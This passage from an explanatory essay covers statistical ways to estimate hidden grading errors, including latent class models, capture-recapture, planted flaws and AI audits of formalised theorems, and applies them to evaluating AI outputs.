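A latent class model treats each item's true grade as a hidden (latent) category and estimates the error rates that best explain the grades people gave. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced such a model for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the right one.

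The calculation starts with a guess at each item's true grade, such as the majority grade. It treats the guesses as correct and counts how often each grader errs. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true grade for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), 20% of items belong to category A and 80% to category B. The first annotator labels 75% of A items as A, but also 40% of B items. For the second annotator the figures are 65% and 30%, and for the third they are 90% and 20%. If the first two choose A for an item and the third chooses B, the model compares

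A: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

B: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the item belongs to A is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators chose A. The same calculation gives the probability that a unanimous grade is wrong. But multiplying the annotators' rates is valid only if their errors are independent given the true category.

Even with that assumption, two graders do not provide enough information. Their grades give only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of outputs that are flawed, and two error rates for each grader, one on flawed outputs and one on correct ones.

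| Grades available | Independent numbers | Unknowns if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders | 3 | 5 |
| Two graders, plus an adjudicator on disputed items | 5 | 7 |
| Three graders on every item | 7 | 7 |
| Two graders on two groups of items | 6 | 6 |

An adjudicator who sees only disputed items adds two numbers to the data, but also two unknown error rates. If the adjudicator is always right, those two unknowns disappear, leaving five numbers to estimate five unknowns. Having three graders grade every item also gives just enough numbers to estimate the unknowns. In *randomLCA*, a paper on software for these models, Beath (2017) notes that a model needs a fourth grader if it also allows some items to be harder than others.

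The last row of the table comes from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). They give two tests to two populations that differ in how common a disease is, and assume that each test has the same error rates in both. The second population then adds three numbers but only one unknown, the share of its people who have the disease.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, using results from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 other patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, so the estimates appear accurate.

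The same model implies that both tests were wrong on about one of the 1,796 people on whom they agreed. That figure comes from multiplying the two tests' error rates, which assumes that the tests err independently, and checking each error rate separately can't confirm it. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests.

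For graders, the two populations could be the outputs of two AI systems, one more accurate than the other. The graders would then have to be equally good at spotting both systems' flaws, which is unlikely if the better system's flaws are subtler.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an application to human judgment in which researchers had both the judge's and the jury's verdicts for 411 American trials from the 1950s. Using burglary and car theft as the two populations, they estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and judges 1.2%. They also estimated that judges convicted no innocent defendants, but that estimate is almost worthless because its standard error was 40 percentage points.

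The judge and jury also hear the same evidence, so a convincing but mistaken witness could mislead both. Spencer doubts that their error rates are constant, because some cases are harder than others.

### Different models can fit the same grades

Some latent class models allow for shared errors, but the user has to specify how the errors are related. Albert and Dodd (2004) show in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that a wrong choice biases the estimated error rates, and that with only a few tests, the usual measures of fit may not be enough to tell which model is right.

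A simple example with two graders shows the problem. Suppose they assess 1,000 outputs from each of two AI systems and never reject a correct one. For the first system, both graders reject 96 outputs, each rejects another 24 that the other accepts, and both accept 856. For the second system, all the rejection counts are twice as high. Two explanations fit these counts exactly.

| | Graders miss flaws independently | Graders' misses have a correlation of 0.5 |
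|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws each grader misses | 20% | 40% |
| Flawed outputs, first system | 150 | 200 |
| Flawed outputs, second system | 300 | 400 |
| Flaws both graders miss, first system | 6 | 56 |
| Flaws both graders miss, second system | 12 | 112 |

The two columns differ ninefold in the number of hidden errors, and the grades provide no evidence for one over the other. Hui and Walter's method would return the first column because it assumes that the graders' errors are independent. The method estimates as many unknowns as there are numbers in the data, so no data are left to test that assumption.

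Adding a third grader doesn't solve the problem. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, explain that three tests are not enough to check whether the tests' errors are independent, because fitting the model uses all the information in the data. They applied the standard model to three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known. Spencer compares the resulting estimates with the true error rates.

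| Hearing test | False positives: model | False positives: true | Missed cases: model | Missed cases: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model greatly overestimates the accuracy of every test. It assumes that all agreement between tests comes from their accuracy, so when two tests make the same mistake, their agreement is treated as evidence that both are right. When at least two tests indicated a hearing impairment, the model estimated the probability of impairment at 78% or more. But diagnosing impairment whenever at least two tests indicate it would wrongly diagnose 42% of the subjects without an impairment and miss 30% of those with one.

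Spencer gives a second example, from a survey of University of Maryland graduates by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau. The survey asked in three different ways whether a graduate had ever received a poor grade, and the researchers compared the answers with university records. A latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of the graduates with a grade of D or F, but it actually missed 26.2%. Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade, or preferred not to mention it, probably answered the first and third questions the same way, and the model treated this consistency as evidence that their answers were correct.

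Spencer builds on a proof that the model's error rates can't be higher than the true ones if the tests do better than chance under the model and the truth affects the results only through the model's hidden category. In effect, the hidden category is the one that makes the tests look most accurate.

The more flexible models may still be worth using. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people and found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results. Allowing for shared errors reduced precision only slightly, even when there were none, so they recommend doing so by default. But one of the five tests worked differently from the other four, and the models assumed its errors were independent of theirs. A team of graders would need at least one member whose errors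 were known to be unrelated to everyone else's.

More graders would help in principle. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Few evaluations could afford ten experts per output. A cheaper remedy is to establish the truth for some items. According to a summary from the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that a reference standard on even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. This would still require an expert audit, though perhaps a smaller one.

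### Estimating unseen flaws from the overlap

If graders record each flaw they find, a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many flaws there are. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one grader finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second grader found 18 of the first grader's 30, or 60%. If the second grader also found 60% of all the flaws, then 24 is 60% of the total:

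estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the two graders found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different flaws, so both missed an estimated 4. If each flaw is in a separate output, the 18 flaws that only one grader found are in disputed outputs, and the 4 that both missed are in outputs that both accepted.

The weak point is the step from 60% of the first grader's flaws to 60% of all flaws. The flaws that the first grader found are likely to be the easier ones, and the second grader will do worse on the rest. If *p1* and *p2* are the shares of all flaws that each grader finds, and *c* is the covariance between their detections, then on average

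estimated total ≈ true total × p1 × p2 / (p1 × p2 + c)

If the covariance is positive, the estimate is too low. The same counts of 30, 24 and 18 fit a true total of 50, with 14 missed by both graders, if the correlation between their detections is 0.29. They fit a total of 60, with 24 missed by both, if the correlation is 0.41. These correlations are not extreme. In an earlier example, two graders who separately struggled with the same hard tenth of items had an error correlation of 0.33.

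If graders never reject a correct output, capture-recapture gives the same estimate as a latent class model with independent errors. For the first AI system in the table of two explanations, each grader rejected 120 outputs and both rejected 96 of the same ones, so the estimated total number of incorrect outputs is 120 × 120 / 96 = 150.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If 6 of the first grader's 30 flaws are not real, and the second grader did not report them, the correct calculation is 24 × 24 / 18 = 32. An adjudicator should therefore confirm the disputed flaws before anyone counts them. The team also has to decide when two comments describe the same flaw, since treating different flaws as the same one increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

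Once the team has confirmed the flaws, a high estimate is a good reason to recheck the accepted outputs. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that few errors remain, because the estimate can also be low when both graders tend to miss the same flaws.

### Planting known errors

A team can measure shared misses directly by adding outputs with known flaws to the graders' normal work, without identifying them, and counting how many both graders accept. The team removes all of these test outputs before calculating the system's score.

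In the earlier example of system B, each grader missed 40% of the flaws and both missed 16%. Suppose a team plants 50 flawed outputs that are equally hard to judge, and both graders accept 8 of them. The team estimates that they jointly miss 8 / 50 = 16% of flaws. The final labels for the real outputs include 168 flawed ones, which should be 84% of the total:

estimated flawed outputs = 168 / (1 − 0.16) = 200

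The estimate of 32 hidden false acceptances is correct in this case. Unlike capture-recapture, the method works however correlated the graders' misses are, because it measures how often both miss the same flaw. The estimate is rough with 50 planted outputs. Both graders missed the flaw in 8 of them, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 7% to 29% for the rate of shared misses, or about 13 to 69 hidden false acceptances.

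The planted flaws must be as hard to notice as the real ones, as with flaws planted to test an auditor. If the graders jointly missed only 4% of the planted flaws because those were more obvious, the team would estimate 7 hidden false acceptances instead of 32. Planted flaws also can't be used to measure false rejections. For that, a team would have to plant outputs it knows to be correct, including some with unusual but valid reasoning.

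Ospanov and colleagues built olympiad solutions with planted errors. Comparing the two human annotators' scores with the planted deductions could show how often both overlooked the same error.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The AI models found nearly everything in the first set, so Litvak made the task harder by also deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

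The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The other 7 were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, and no system flagged their absence. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

The pooled result shows that combining reviewers helps, but also that they tend to miss the same errors. If five of the systems, each from a different company (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine.ink and Reviewer3), had missed errors independently, only about 2 of the 100 errors would have gone unnoticed by all five, but at least 7 did.

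Litvak did not measure false positives. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. The other comments could be false alarms or real problems that were already in the papers. An AI model matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the matching.

Litvak considers a way to correct for differences between planted and real errors. If reviewers find only 10% of the planted errors of some type, each real error of that type that they find would count as ten. The correction fails for types that no reviewer finds, because it would require dividing by zero.

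### When another reviewer adds nothing

In *JABER*, a paper on a method for deciding when to stop checking a label, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) work out when asking more people fails to deal with a possible shared error.

They distinguish between inspecting a label and obtaining a fresh one. An inspector sees the current label and approves or rejects it. To obtain a fresh label, someone judges the item anew, and the team compares the result with the current label. In one of their examples, the first annotator chooses between two AI responses and wrongly prefers the longer one. Inspectors who also favour long responses will tend to approve that choice.

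In their model, *w* measures how well inspectors can tell right labels from wrong ones, and *d* measures how strongly a shared bias pushes them towards approval. The chances of approval are

correct label, no bias: 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

wrong label, with bias: 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − w)))

When *d* = 2*w*, inspectors are as likely to approve a wrong label that the bias favours as they are to approve a correct one. For example, if unbiased inspectors approve 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, a bias of this strength makes them approve 80% of the wrong labels it favours. The approvals then look the same as they would for a correct label, however many inspectors there are.

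Suppose a label is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 8 of 10 inspectors approve it. A calculation that treats the inspectors as independent multiplies the odds that the label is right by 4 for each approval and divides them by 4 for each rejection, giving 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. Yang and colleagues prove that this false certainty keeps growing with further inspections whenever the bias makes inspectors more likely than not to approve a wrong label.

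If the calculation includes a 30% chance that the bias is present, the probability that the label is right settles at 70% as inspections continue at the same approval rate. The inspections can rule out other explanations, but they can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias supports.

A new label can help separate correct labels from shared errors if the bias affects it differently. If the new labeller is right 80% of the time and does not share the bias, a matching label raises the probability that the old one is right from 70% to about 90%, and a different label lowers it to about 37%. But if the bias distorts the new labeller's judgment as much, relative to its accuracy, as it distorts the inspectors', the new label doesn't help tell them apart.

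This is another reason for a team rechecking agreed items to hide the existing grade from the new grader, and to choose someone who is unlikely to make the same errors as the original graders.

Yang and colleagues' method, JABER, uses this model to choose whether to accept a label, inspect it, send it to an arbitrator or get a new one. In a test with AI models on a fact-checking dataset, it made no labelling errors. It cost 2.7% less than a version that ignored how correctness and bias were related, and 17% less than a version that planned only one step ahead. To use it, a team has to specify how strong the biases are and how likely they are to be present, and it can't work out those numbers from agreement between graders.

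### AI review and formal proof checking

AI reviewers can cheaply reread every item the human graders agreed on, and their mistakes may differ from the graders'. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports how much such a reviewer can find after human checking.

They translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They wrote only the statements and left the proofs for others to supply. The work took ten months, and mathematicians experienced in Lean reviewed each statement in depth. The team then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra.

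| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mistake in the team's formal statement | 11 |
| Missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |

Mathematicians checked the AI findings by hand and corrected all the problems before releasing the dataset. At least 22% of the statements had therefore passed human review with a mistake. These mistakes show that careful experts can approve a subtly wrong statement, and that AI can find mistakes they missed. They are not strictly concordant errors, because the reviewers were checking a colleague's translation, whereas two graders would each have judged it separately.

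The missing assumptions in the papers were mostly trivial, but without them the theorems were false. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of certain sets. The paper didn't say that ℓ must be at least 2, and the bound fails when ℓ is 1 because log 1 is zero. Browning and colleagues observe that authors sometimes rely on unwritten conventions that experts know. Two expert graders could both supply such a condition from memory without noticing that it was missing.

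The audit instructions encouraged the AI models to test special cases and look for disproofs. A specific counterexample is useful because a person can check it without trusting the model that found it.

Formal proof checking gives a stronger but narrower guarantee than human or AI review. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions. Lean would reject the step in the earlier example that treats *n* as prime, even if it looked natural to two graders. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, and Browning and colleagues' 11 mistakes were mismatches of this kind. Another collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections for such mismatches.

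Many results are also hard to state formally. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their main theorems would be to formalise. They formalised 36 of the 40 easiest and none of the 74 rated 4 or 5. Most medical advice has no comparable proof to check.

A team that uses an AI reviewer has to check the flagged items before changing any grades. Suppose 35 of the 880 items that both graders agreed on have wrong grades, and the reviewer flags 70% of those and 10% of the correctly graded items. It would flag about 25 wrong grades and 85 correct ones. Changing every flagged grade would therefore introduce more errors than it fixed, but an expert who read the roughly 110 flagged items could correct most of the 35 errors.

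An item that the AI reviewer does not flag can still be wrong. In this example, about 10 errors would remain among the 771 unflagged items, an error rate of 1.4%. If the reviewer caught only 30% of the errors, the rate among unflagged items would be 3.1%, not much lower than the original 4%. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged about a third of the problems, but Epoch AI eventually changed or removed 42%. Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected, since leading models often make the same mistakes.

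The team won't know which of these cases it is in unless it finds out how many errors the AI reviewer misses. To do that, it can have experts regrade a random sample of the unflagged items as well as check the flagged ones.
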